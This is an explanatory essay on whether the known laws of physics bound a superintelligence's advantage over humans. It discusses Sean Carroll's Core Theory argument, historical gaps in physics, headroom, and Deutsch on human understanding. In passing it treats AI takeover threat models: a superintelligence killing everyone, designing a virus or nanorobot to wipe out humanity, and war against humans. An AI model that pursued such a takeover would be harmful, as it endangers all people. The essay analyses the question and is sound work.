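# Does knowing the laws of physics limit what a superintelligence could do?

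## What the argument says and the distinctions it needs

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, while obeying the same physical laws as everything else. Nobody has built one. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much such a system could do, and part of the disagreement is about physics. Some hold that scientists already know the laws governing everyday matter, so a superintelligence could do better than humans but could not do anything that would look like magic to them. Others reply that some laws may still be undiscovered, or that the known laws permit so many devices that a superintelligence would keep surprising humans anyway. The dispute bears on whether humans could compete with a superintelligence in engineering or hold out against one in a war.

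People usually state the argument from known physics in one line. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a 2025 forum post, opens with a blog commenter's argument that intelligence is not magic, so a superintelligent AI could do nothing too weird and life would go on much as usual. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a superintelligence would kill everybody, thought the objection common enough to answer in print. *Resources for Chapter 6*, a page of the book's online supplement, lists "Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" among the questions the chapter addresses. In full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions.

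1. Physicists already know the laws that govern the matter a superintelligence would work with.
2. A superintelligence must obey those laws.
3. Whatever obeys known laws, humans can foresee, or at least understand once they see it.
4. So a superintelligence's advantage over humans is bounded.
5. So humans could stay competitive with it.

Both sides accept premise 2. At the end of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a superintelligence pushes its technology up to the limits of physical possibility. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they say it is easier to predict that technology will get close to those limits than to predict any particular machine.

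The other steps need testing. The next two sections cover premise 1. The first presents the physicist Sean Carroll's case that the laws of everyday matter are complete, and the second presents the case for undiscovered physics. The sections on unforeseen designs and on designing without experiments test premise 3. The sections on physical limits and on games with known rules address conclusion 4, and the sections on engineering and war address conclusion 5.

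### Laws, consequences and the state of the world

A person can know every relevant law without knowing what follows from the laws or what the world is like now. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace distinguished these kinds of knowledge in 1814, in a passage that Heninger and Johnson (2023) quote in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Laplace imagined an intelligence that could see the whole future as plainly as the past. It would need to know all the forces of nature, which is all that Premise 1 supplies, but it would also need to know where everything was at one instant and have enough capacity to process the data.

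Physicists know the laws that govern a block of silicon, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, but they cannot work out how well it conducts electricity from those laws alone if they do not know what impurities it contains. Very pure silicon conducts poorly at room temperature. Replacing one silicon atom in ten million with phosphorus makes the block conduct more than a hundred thousand times better, because each phosphorus atom adds an electron that can move freely. The same tiny amount of boron also makes silicon conduct, but by leaving gaps where electrons are missing. If one half of the block contains phosphorus and the other half contains boron, current passes easily in only one direction. An engineer cannot deduce from the equations which of these blocks is on the bench and has to measure it.

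Now suppose someone gives the engineer a list of every atom in the block and its position. She has the laws and the state, but she still has to work out what the block will do. The physicists Laughlin and Pines (2000) write in *The Theory of Everything* that the equations for everyday matter are known, but nobody can solve them accurately for more than about ten particles. If it takes N numbers to write down the quantum state of one particle, it takes N^k for k particles. With N at a thousand, ten particles need 10^30 numbers, and the block has about 5 × 10^22 atoms.

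Physicists get around this with approximations, which work very well for plain silicon and less reliably for unfamiliar arrangements. Even so, the consequences of physical laws can be discovered long after the laws themselves. Quantum mechanics took its modern form in the mid-1920s, but Bell Labs didn't build the first working transistor until 1947, using germanium, an element closely related to silicon. Richard Feynman made the same point about chemistry in *The Relation of Physics to Other Sciences*, a chapter of his *Lectures on Physics*. He wrote that quantum mechanics explains chemical reactions in principle, though "we may know the rules, but we cannot play very well".

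The cosmologist James Hartle listed the same gaps for a 1995 workshop. In *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of Quantum Cosmology* he points out that Newton's equations can compress a century of planetary observations into two short pieces of text, one stating the theory and the other giving the planets' positions and velocities at a single moment. Without those positions and velocities, the equations cannot predict where Mars will be tonight. Hartle recalls his colleague Murray Gell-Mann asking him, "If you know the wave function of the universe, why aren't you rich?" (The wave function is the quantum description of a system's state.) He answered that even a law fixing how the universe began would predict very little with certainty, and not much that anyone could profit from. He also adds a limit that applies to premise 1 itself, which is that people arrive at laws by induction and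 testing, so there may be limits to how well they can know them.

Premise 1 of the argument from known physics makes humans and a superintelligence equal only in their knowledge of the laws. A superintelligence would still need instruments to find out the present state of the world, though it might own more of them or infer more from each reading. Working out consequences takes thought, and a superintelligence could do more of it than humans can.

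### Plans nobody foresaw and plans nobody would recognise

Premise 3 joins foreseeing a plan and understanding it once it is in view with an "or", but a person can do the second without the first. An unanticipated strategy is a plan that an observer would not have thought of but can see will work once someone shows it to him. Yudkowsky (2015) gives the standard example in *Cognitive uncontainability*. Someone in the eleventh century wants to cool a house, and one solution is to bring cool water from the nearby river and run it over surfaces indoors. He may not have thought of that, but he will see the sense in it as soon as somebody suggests it.

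An unrecognisable strategy is one that an observer would not expect to work even when shown it in full, because he lacks some fact or law on which it depends. The plan of an air conditioner is an example for someone who has never heard of electricity and does not know how pressure and temperature are related. An electric motor drives a compressor, which squeezes a vapour and so heats it. The hot vapour passes through a coil outdoors, gives up its heat to the air and turns to liquid. The liquid goes through a narrow valve into pipe at lower pressure, where it turns cold and evaporates, taking heat out of the room. The observer sees a closed loop of pipe with a pump in it and no reason why the room should get cooler, so he would not expect the plan to work, even though it is complete and correct.

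The hope of foreseeing everything is the weaker half of premise 3. Yudkowsky observes that anyone who could predict each move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. In engineering, the trouble is the size of the design space, the set of all arrangements of matter that the known laws permit. Even in a speck of silicon with only a thousand atomic sites, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to place ten phosphorus atoms.

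The Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* uses that term for fields like this. A domain is rich, relative to some intelligence, when that intelligence cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot easily use the known mechanics to rule outcomes out. Domains range from noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) on paper, at the poor end, to the real world, at the rich end.

Someone who defends premise 3 can give up the claim about foresight and defend only the claim about understanding. The air conditioner example helps him more than it first seems to. The medieval householder didn't know the relevant laws, but if premise 1 is right, a modern engineer knows all the laws that matter, so the example doesn't describe her position. Yudkowsky, however, requires only that the agent know some *fact* that the observer does not. That fact can be a consequence that nobody has worked out, or a part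 of the present state that nobody has measured, rather than a law.

A chemist given the full atomic plan of an unfamiliar catalyst knows the laws that govern it, but she may be unable to say whether it works until she has run a long computation or made some and tested it. So unrecognisable strategies can exist even if premise 1 is true. But the chemist needs time and a laboratory to find out, whereas the householder needed several centuries of physics.

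How much any of this should worry people is a separate question, because surprise and strength do not always go together. Yudkowsky notes that an AI less competent than people overall can still baffle them by searching where they find it hard to look. A stronger opponent can also win with a strategy that people did not anticipate but can understand afterwards. For example, a chess novice who loses to a strong program can often follow the winning attack when he replays the game. So even if a superintelligence could do nothing that looks like magic, it might still win.

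### What "bounded" can mean

The word "bounded" in conclusion 4 covers three claims: that some feats are impossible, that every performance has a maximum, and that the superintelligence's lead over humans is small. Physics supports the first two well, but conclusion 5 depends on the third.

No chemical reaction turns lead into gold, and no machine gives out more energy than it takes in. These limits apply to everyone equally, so they are little help in judging who is ahead. For example, an army with rifles has an advantage over an army with spears, even though both are bound by conservation of energy.

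Maxima take slightly more care. A physical limit is a maximum that follows from the laws of physics and that no design can exceed, such as the speed of light, or the Carnot efficiency, which is the largest share of heat that an engine working between two given temperatures can turn into work. Headroom is the ratio between a physical limit and the best that present technology achieves. For some quantity where more is better, write L for the limit, H for the best that humans manage today and M for what a superintelligence would manage. Physics guarantees that M ≤ L. Dividing both sides by H gives

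M/H ≤ L/H

so the lead cannot exceed the headroom, and nothing further follows. If the headroom is 1.1, the lead is small. If it is ten thousand, the lead may be enormous even though a maximum exists.

For speed of thought, the number could be that large. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire at most about a hundred times a second. They suppose that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. At a billion switches a second, that allows a million spike-equivalents a second, ten thousand times the neuron's rate. At that ratio, a year of human thinking takes about 53 minutes. They use this to illustrate what physics permits and say they are not predicting what it takes to simulate a neuron in full. The speedup also applies only to thinking,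 so an experiment that needs a week in an incubator would still take a week.

Other tasks have hardly any headroom. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses the word a little more broadly, to mean room above human performance at any task. Humans already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and they have probably got most of the possible value out of the fork. There is much more headroom in tasks where thinking time is the bottleneck, and in tasks that humans do by clumsy methods, like arithmetic with the few digits a person can hold in mind. The essay's guess is that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but it treats the question as open.

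Headroom can also be small because a task is too hard for anyone. Heninger and Johnson make this case with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, since 2^10 is about a thousand. Some of the uncertainty comes from atomic scales, and no instrument can remove it. The ceiling on such predictions is therefore low, even for an unlimited intelligence. Heninger and Johnson add that many tasks still have ample headroom.

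*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason magazine's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that markets, societies and ecosystems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to let them run. It concludes that a superintelligence trying to steer civilisation "would face the same irreducible uncertainties that limit human planners". That may be true, but a shared limit makes two competitors equal only if both have already reached it. A national weather service and a farmer looking at the sky face the same chaotic atmosphere, yet the weather service is much better at forecasting the day after tomorrow.

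There is also a gap between conclusion 4 and conclusion 5, because even a small lead can matter in a competitive task, where what counts is being better than the opponent. As AI Impacts notes, a slight edge can keep bringing benefits for as long as the other side keeps competing. A missile defence that is ten per cent too slow may be useless, whereas a fork that is ten per cent better is about ten per cent more useful.

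The inference can also fail in the other direction, since humans could stay competitive with a much more intelligent AI. Humans would start with the money, allies and legal rights, and AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence must eventually outweigh all of those. The fair comparison is also between the AI and people using the best available AI tools, not people working unaided.

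## The case that known physics limits what could surprise us

The most careful argument for premise 1, that physicists already know the laws governing the matter a superintelligence would work with, is in the physicist Sean Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). (One thing supervenes on another if it cannot change unless the other changes too.) Carroll does not discuss AI, but he concludes that there is good reason to think the everyday world, including people and planets, doesn't depend on any undiscovered particles or forces.

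He limits the claim to what he calls the everyday-life regime, the energies, densities and temperatures that people ordinarily meet. This includes sunlight, although explaining it takes nuclear reactions inside the Sun, but excludes black holes, neutron stars, the early universe and dark matter. He thinks the Core Theory is complete within this regime. It combines the Standard Model of particle physics (the theory of the known particles and of every force except gravity) with general relativity for weak gravity.

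The Core Theory is a theory of fields. A field has a value at every point in space, and in quantum physics its energy comes in separate lumps called particles. An electron, for example, is a lump of energy in the electron field. Carroll's argument has six steps.

1. There are good reasons to think that the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is a theory of that form, and it agrees with every experiment so far in the everyday-life regime.
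3. There are only two ways to modify such a theory: change how the known fields behave, or add new fields.
4. A change in the known fields large enough to matter in everyday life would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments constrain it as well.
5. Experiments also show that any new field must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
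6. So there is good reason to believe that physicists know the laws underlying everyday life completely.

### Effective field theory and the energy cutoff

An effective field theory lets physicists describe what happens at low energies without knowing what happens at high ones. Engineers do something similar when they use water's density and viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) to calculate how it flows through a pipe, without following the molecules. The molecules affect the flow only through those two measured numbers. The method breaks down for a channel only a few molecules wide.

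In particle physics, short distances correspond to high energies, so the boundary between what the theory covers and what it leaves out is an energy, called the cutoff and written Λ. Physicists need a cutoff because the quantum calculation for two electrons scattering off each other adds up everything that could happen in between, including the brief appearance of particles with enormous energies. Nobody knows what physics is like at those energies, and a sum that includes all of them often comes out infinite. In the early 1970s the physicist Kenneth Wilson worked out a systematic way to stop the sum at Λ. Physics above Λ then affects low-energy experiments only through the numbers in the theory that physicists can measure, such as masses and charges, and through an endless series of extra terms.

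The extra terms are small because each is divided by a power of Λ. When particles collide at energy E, a term divided by Λ^2 changes the result by a fraction of roughly (E/Λ)^2. Carroll sets Λ for the Core Theory at 10^11 electron volts (eV), where one electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful accelerator, collides protons at 10^13 eV, but each proton's energy is spread over many smaller particles. He therefore takes 10^11 eV, which is far above everyday energies, as the energy up to which experimenters have explored individual collisions.

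| What | Energy per particle (eV) |
|---|---|
| Proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Electron's bond to a hydrogen nucleus | 13.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium with tritium | 1.8 × 10^7 |
| Top of the everyday-life regime, with a safety margin | 10^9 |
| Cutoff for the Core Theory | 10^11 |

At the energies typical of chemistry, about 10 eV, (E/Λ)^2 is 10^-20. At the top of the everyday-life regime it is still only one part in ten thousand. These figures are good estimates of the extra terms' size only if the number multiplying each term is around one and not, say, a trillion. Carroll calls this a "natural" expectation. It holds in the cases where physicists know the full high-energy theory and can calculate the numbers, but he doesn't claim to have proved it in general.

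The table gives energy per particle, so building something bigger is not enough to leave the regime. A moving freight train has a lot of energy, but each proton in it has very little. Power stations, nuclear reactors and hydrogen bombs all fall inside the regime, and so would most of what people imagine a superintelligence building.

Newton's law of gravity says that two masses M and m at a distance r attract each other with a force GMm/r^2, where G is a constant. Nothing in this formula shows where the law should stop working. It turned out to be slightly wrong for the orbit of Mercury, the planet deepest in the Sun's gravity, but before anyone had checked, it might just as well have failed where gravity is very weak, at high speeds, or for antimatter. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a blog post, raises an obvious objection to Carroll's argument, which is that leading thinkers could have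 claimed at many points in history that they knew everyday physics completely. Carroll's best answer is that Newton's theory had passed every test at the time, but the theory we have now also comes with an estimate of where it should fail.

The estimate assumes quantum mechanics, Einstein's special relativity, and the principle that widely separated experiments don't affect each other. The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that any deeper theory that respects these assumptions and has particles at low energies will look like a quantum field theory at those energies. The deeper theory could be string theory, or one in which space comes in tiny separate pieces. Weinberg called his result a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously. Experimenters have tested the assumptions very precisely, though any of them could still be only approximately true.

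### Searching for particles nobody has seen

Even if physicists know exactly how the known fields behave, they might have missed a field. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, a blog post about a talk he gave, Carroll addresses this possibility separately, with an argument that relies on a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry.

Suppose an unknown particle X drifts through everything and affects how batteries or brains work. To do that, it has to interact with ordinary matter, such as electrons, by exchanging another particle, Y. An electron and an X come in, exchange a Y, and go out again. Crossing symmetry lets physicists turn a diagram of this process on its side and read off another process that must also be possible, with a related strength. Particles that move backward in time in the turned diagram count as antiparticles. The turned diagram shows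 an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, annihilating into a Y, which then turns into an X and an anti-X. So if X can affect electrons at all, physicists can make it by colliding electrons with positrons at high enough energy.

An X particle would leave no track in a detector, since anything that did would have been found long ago, but it would affect the decay of the Z boson, a heavy particle that decays almost as soon as it forms. The more kinds of particle a Z can decay into, the faster it decays, and the wider the spread of energies that experimenters measure. Physicists at the Large Electron-Positron Collider, the Large Hadron Collider's predecessor at CERN, measured this spread and expressed it as a number of neutrino types. They got 2.9840 ± 0.0082, and the Core Theory has three. One more particle that interacted as strongly as a neutrino would have raised the figure to nearly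 four, a change of more than a hundred times the quoted error.

Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 40 protons (4 × 10^10 eV) interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos hardly interact with it. About ten trillion of them cross each square centimetre near the Earth every second, and by his estimate roughly one will hit an atom in a typical person's body during a lifetime. A particle that made any difference to a battery would have to interact with matter far more than neutrinos do.

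Present accelerators can't produce particles much heavier than 10^11 eV, but astronomers can limit how common such particles are, because their total mass can't exceed that of the dark matter. For particles of 10^11 eV, the limit is about three per litre of space in the solar system, compared with about 3 × 10^25 molecules in a litre of water.

A new force could also go undetected in colliders if it were too weak to detect between individual particles but added up across many of them, as gravity does. Experimenters look for such a "fifth force" by measuring the pull between objects of different chemical composition. They have found that any new force with a range of a tenth of a millimetre or more must be weaker than gravity, and at a range of a millimetre it must be at least a thousand times weaker. Gravity between two objects that fit on a workbench is already too weak to matter in most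 machines.

The limits are looser at shorter distances. A force with a range of a thousandth of a millimetre could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only about 10^-27 times the strength of electromagnetism. At the size of an atom, the limit is a millionth of the strength of electromagnetism. Carroll argues that the electric forces left over between atoms would swamp a force that weak.

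### What Carroll says about technology and what he leaves open

Carroll thinks new physics has largely stopped leading to new technology. Electromagnetism, quantum theory and nuclear physics all led to new machines, but he says the last newly discovered particle or force that anyone put to practical use was arguably the pion, in 1947. Since then, engineers have found better ways to manipulate particles and forces that were already known, and he includes quantum computers in this. Any undiscovered particles either need an accelerator costing billions of dollars to make, and then decay almost instantly, or interact so weakly that nobody could do much with them. If he is right, a superintelligence could discover new physics and still have no use for it.

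The Core Theory would still be right about everyday matter even if physicists found a deeper theory. In a post for Discover magazine, Carroll points out that Newton's theory of gravity is still good enough for flying a rocket to the Moon, even though describing black holes requires general relativity. He expects that people a thousand years from now will still describe their surroundings in terms of electrons, protons and neutrons.

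He explicitly doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished, which dark matter alone would refute, or that he has proved the Core Theory is enough, even for everyday life. The theory could fall short if some force depended on how particles were arranged, so that a brain produced it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles did not. He knows of no careful study of that possibility and sees little reason to expect such a force. The theory could also fall short if the apparently random results of quantum measurements had a hidden pattern, or if the world weren't entirely physical.

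For superintelligence, the most important question Carroll leaves open is what follows from the laws. His 2010 blog post *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, where he first made the claim, lists problems that knowing the laws has not solved: predicting the weather, curing cancer, explaining consciousness and understanding high-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at much warmer temperatures than older superconductors can. Nobody expects the explanation for these materials to involve a new particle. As with the transistor, the discovery came well after the laws were known, when two IBM researchers in Zurich found the first such material in 1986 by testing ceramics in a laboratory.

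### From known laws to familiar machines

Ted Sanders, who has a doctorate in applied physics and works at OpenAI, argues that a superintelligence's inventions would look fairly familiar. He says it might refine physics but very likely wouldn't overturn the laws people already know, so machines that make the best use of those laws may resemble the ones people have built. He makes this argument in a forum post, *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, such as a chess program, and AGI is artificial general intelligence). The post is an edited excerpt from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which estimates a 0.4 per cent chance that by 2043 AGI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

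Sanders's best example is energy. A superintelligence that wants to do anything on a large scale needs energy, and there are few sources of it. The Sun supplies sunlight, wind, rivers, plants and fossil fuels, the Earth supplies geothermal heat and nuclear fuel, and the Moon drives the tides. Any heat engine has to obey the Carnot limit, even one designed by a superintelligence. The superintelligence then has to move the energy to where it is needed, probably as fuel, electricity or light, and probably through a branching network like today's grids and pipelines. Sanders suspects that humans would at least have considered whatever a superintelligence built to supply its energy. He would not count working fusion plants, superconducting power lines or wireless power as surprises, because people have already thought of them.

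He also describes how he thinks a superintelligence would invent a fusion power plant. It would start from the known ways of confining plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens), run imperfect simulations, and choose experiments to fill in what the simulations missed. It might run better simulations and more efficient experiments than humans do, but it would go through the same stages rather than think for a moment and produce a perfect design.

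Sanders's most ordinary example is making more paperclips. A superintelligence would probably recommend good equipment, large factories close to metal and energy, cheap but adequate alloys, and a distribution network with stocks along the way to meet unexpected demand, much as a management consultant would. Sanders compares this with ideas about the shape of the Earth. Greek philosophers in the fifth century BCE thought it was a sphere, which was roughly right, and Newton later corrected this to a slightly flattened sphere.

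The energy example is persuasive about energy sources. Energy is conserved, so no invention can remove the need for a supply, and physicists have a good idea of what supplies exist. But "energy from the Sun" is a very broad category. Someone in 1800, thinking of firewood and windmills, could have predicted that people would always depend on the Sun for energy. He would have been largely right, but he would have had no idea what a solar panel was. He lacked some of the relevant laws that a modern engineer has, so the example shows only that someone can correctly predict an energy source while knowing almost nothing about the machine that will harness it.

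With paperclips, the advice looks familiar partly because Sanders describes the job in familiar terms, as bringing in metal ore, rearranging its atoms into paperclips and sending them out. A commenter under the post asked why an AI would stick to ordinary factories when living things already run on molecular machinery. Sanders may be right that it would, since bending steel wire is cheap and works well, but we can't tell which method is best just from knowing that both obey the laws of physics.

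In the parent paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were writing about AI that does ordinary economic work in bulk. They explicitly set aside scenarios in which a superintelligence does one exceptional thing, such as designing a virus or a nanorobot to wipe out humanity, because the cost of routine work is irrelevant to those. Energy supply and paperclips are good examples for the economic question, but they are less helpful for judging whether a single unfamiliar device could do a lot of damage.

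### Deutsch on what people can understand

Even if a superintelligence builds unfamiliar machines, people may always be able to come to understand them. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, gives the strongest reason for believing this. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) addresses the worry that an AGI's thinking might be as far beyond ours as ours is beyond that of insects.

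Deutsch argues from the theory of computation that a human brain can think anything an AGI can think, unless it lacks the speed or memory. Any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation and that brains have the necessary operations, and he says that technology can equalise speed and memory. People have used tools to think since they invented writing, and whatever hardware speeds up an AGI could speed up human thought too.

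In a January 2022 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, David Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion that some ideas may be beyond humans in the way that quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that if grasping such an idea took a special piece of brain, people could build an artificial part that sent the same signals and connect it up. In his view, people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, people could eventually understand any strategy they can't recognise at first. A householder who can't see why an air conditioner would cool his room, for example, could learn the physics that explains it.

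Being able to understand something in principle doesn't depend on speed, memory or cost, but doing so in practice does. A single chip in a modern data centre can do about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Someone working with pencil and paper, at one operation every ten seconds, would need about 300 million years to follow what the chip did in one second. She could carry out every step correctly and still not know why it was there or what the calculation was for.

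Deutsch makes an exception for speed. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. He says that people could not solve many cases of it within the age of the universe. Thirty cities allow about 4 × 10^30 possible round trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would take about ten thousand times the age of the universe. A good modern program solves a thirty-city case in seconds because it can rule out huge numbers of bad routes without checking each one. Two competitors can therefore both understand the problem perfectly, and the one with the better method will still finish far sooner.

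Technology could close such gaps, as Deutsch says, but somebody has to build it first. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, doubts that people can easily increase the speed and memory of a human brain. An AI's owners can move it to faster hardware whenever they can afford to, but nobody can yet upgrade a brain that way. People can use fast computers as tools, which may be enough for many purposes, but they still think at the speed of a human brain.

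Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* goes further and doubts the claim even in principle. It argues that Rees's suspicion is more scientific because natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes or protein folding. That is a reason for caution, but it proves less than it seems to, because some people understand quantum mechanics even though natural selection didn't shape them to do that either.

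Deutsch also accepts that someone can know a law without knowing everything that follows from it. If the laws of physics contained a function that no computer could evaluate, he says, physicists could still write it down, study its properties and so understand the law, but they could not always calculate what it predicted.

### What the case establishes

Suppose Carroll is right about the laws and Deutsch is right about minds. Then a superintelligence could not use everyday matter to build a machine that worked by a force unknown to physics. If someone claimed it had built an engine that gave out more energy than it took in, or that exceeded the Carnot limit, an engineer could reject the claim without seeing the design. If the superintelligence did something baffling, people could work out how, given enough time, computing power and access to the evidence.

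Premise 1 is well supported. Carroll backs it with measurements, some of them extremely precise, and states the assumptions it needs. The weakest step is from shared laws to foreseeable designs, which is half of premise 3. Carroll's argument doesn't support this step, because he says that knowing the laws leaves open how they play out. Deutsch's doesn't either, because it is about understanding a thing once somebody has explained it, with no limit on how long that takes. Only Sanders argues for the step directly, using examples from industries that people have been improving for a century or more, and he offers it as a suspicion. The step is most reliable where physics allows only a few approaches, as with sources of energy. It is much less reliable in a field like the search for new materials, where people who knew the laws have still had to make the materials and test them.

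## The case that undiscovered physics could still give an advantage

People have been confident about the laws of nature before and turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky relies on this history in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, had complained that people who expect an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as an almost supernatural power. Yudkowsky replied that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the point of view of 1517, because it solves problems, such as cooling a house, in ways that depend on laws nobody knew in 1517. If a superintelligence learned laws that humans don't know, humans could be in the same position.

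### Earlier generations who thought physics was nearly finished

The year 1517 is an easy case, because nobody then had a tested theory of heat or matter. The late nineteenth century is a closer comparison to the present. Physicists had Newton's laws, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the conservation of energy, and some thought the work was almost done.

Max Planck, who began quantum theory in 1900, started studying physics in Munich in 1874. In a 1924 lecture (in *Vorträge und Erinnerungen*, 1949), he recalled asking his teacher Philipp von Jolly about the prospects for a physics student. Von Jolly described physics as almost fully mature. He said there might be a speck of dust or a bubble left to examine in some corner, but theoretical physics was approaching the perfection that geometry had had for centuries.

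In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, a July 1894 address in Chicago, Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the grand underlying principles firmly. He also warned that it is never safe to rule out new marvels. Sixteen months later, Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and in 1897 J. J. Thomson showed that cathode rays, the beams that cross an evacuated tube under high voltage, consist of electrons.

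The missing laws made a large difference to what people could build. An engineer in 1894 estimating the most energy a kilogram of fuel could release would have used chemistry and got about 10^8 joules. Splitting the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium releases about 8 × 10^13 joules, so her limit would have been nearly a million times too low, and any estimate of headroom based on it would have been badly wrong. Today's engineer would use E = mc^2, which gives 9 × 10^16 joules for a kilogram of anything. A new reaction could get closer to that figure than fission does, but could exceed it only if relativity were wrong.

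Carroll's answer to the historical argument is that the old physics had obvious gaps. The blog post *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena* (2010) quotes him as saying that the physics of a century ago couldn't explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. The blogger replies that this is true of 1910 but not of 1880, when physicists had little reason to think that explaining these things would take new laws. A post on the blog site Science 2.0 makes the same objection, arguing that nineteenth-century physicists took the stability of matter for granted and would have had to know what was inside an atom to see a problem.

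The objection is right about tables. Ernest Rutherford didn't discover the atomic nucleus until 1911, and before then physicists couldn't see that, by Maxwell's theory, an atom's electrons should spiral into the nucleus in about a hundred-billionth of a second. But the objection is wrong about the Sun, because physicists in 1880 knew of no energy source that could have kept it shining long enough. Burning coal would have lasted about 5,000 years. The best source they knew of, the Sun's slow contraction under its own gravity, would have lasted about 30 million, and many geologists already thought the Earth was much older than that. Physicists also couldn't explain why hot gases glow only in certain colours. Planck added in his lecture that cathode rays, which turned out to be streams of electrons, were already a puzzle when he was a student, so the electron was one of von Jolly's specks of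 dust.

Nineteenth-century physicists could see that their theories failed to explain some of the behaviour of ordinary matter, though not all of them realised how serious these failures were. We might be underestimating failures in our own theories too. A reader commenting under *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge* imagines physicists who never discovered quantum mechanics and think chemistry is fundamental. They could study photosynthesis and notice nothing wrong, because they would blame every gap in their explanation on the complexity of the process. The reader argues that until someone can derive biology from physics, we can't rule out missing physics.

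In Discover, Carroll replies to arguments of this kind that failing to understand something, such as cancer or consciousness, doesn't imply that everything we think we know might be wrong. I find this persuasive for most of biology, since anything that altered the chemistry of a leaf would have to act on its electrons and nuclei, and experimenters have tested how those behave very thoroughly. It is less persuasive if large collections of particles could follow laws that don't show up when physicists study a few particles at a time.

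The philosopher Emily Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, argues that this is at least possible. Physicists use a procedure called renormalisation to convert a description of nature at one distance scale into a description at another. Adlam argues that the procedure is reversible except at certain special points, so the mathematics doesn't require treating the smallest scale as the one that determines everything else. She doesn't claim to have shown that the smallest scale doesn't determine everything else. Her argument weakens a philosophical assumption behind Carroll's case, but a superintelligence would need an actual physical effect to exploit.

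Science 2.0 gives a different example of an everyday mystery, that we remember the past and not the future. Carroll traces this to the very orderly state of the early universe, and he agrees that nobody knows why the universe began that way. This is a real gap, but engineers already know that disorder increases, and finding out why would not obviously help them prevent it.

### What physicists know is missing

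Physicists already know of several things that the Core Theory leaves out, so the argument that physics is incomplete doesn't have to rely on history.

Astronomers infer from its gravity that dark matter exists. They don't know the mass of its particles, or whether these interact with ordinary matter in any other way. They do know roughly how much of it there is. If it is spread smoothly through our part of the galaxy, the Earth contains about half a kilogram of it at any moment. A machine that could catch every dark matter particle that hit it, and turn all of their mass into energy, would produce roughly ten watts per square metre, about a hundredth of what full sunlight provides.

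**Quantum gravity.** Physicists expect the Core Theory's account of gravity to break down at around 10^28 eV per particle, about 10^15 times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. The collider's ring is 27 kilometres around, and a ring using the same magnets would have to be about 3,000 light years around to reach that energy. Some theories predict a breakdown at much lower energies, but a superintelligence could not build anything on Earth that came close to the usual estimate.

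**Neutrino masses.** The original Standard Model gave neutrinos no mass, but experiments show that at least one kind has a mass of 0.05 eV or more, about a ten-millionth of the electron's. The simplest explanation is one of the extra terms that an effective field theory allows, which would give a mass of about

m ≈ v^2/Λ

where v is 2.5 × 10^11 eV, the energy associated with the Higgs field, and Λ is the energy at which new particles appear. Setting m to 0.05 eV makes Λ about 10^24 eV. The new particles could be much lighter, but then they would have to interact much more weakly, which would make them hard to produce for a different reason.

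The early universe had about a billion and one particles of matter for every billion of antimatter. Almost all the matter and antimatter annihilated, and the leftover matter formed the stars and planets. The Core Theory can't account for an excess that large. Proposed explanations involve energies from about 10^11 eV, which colliders can reach, up to about 10^24 eV.

A failure of the Core Theory at ordinary energies would matter more than any of these, because a superintelligence could study it without a giant accelerator. In a 1903 book quoted by the website Today in Science History, Michelson wrote that physicists should look for future discoveries in the sixth decimal place. One recent candidate appeared in the ninth decimal place, where measurements of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, suggested for more than twenty years that its magnetism was about two parts in a billion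 stronger than theory predicted. In 2025 theorists adopted a new calculation that agrees with the measurements, but they still have to explain why an older method gives a different answer.

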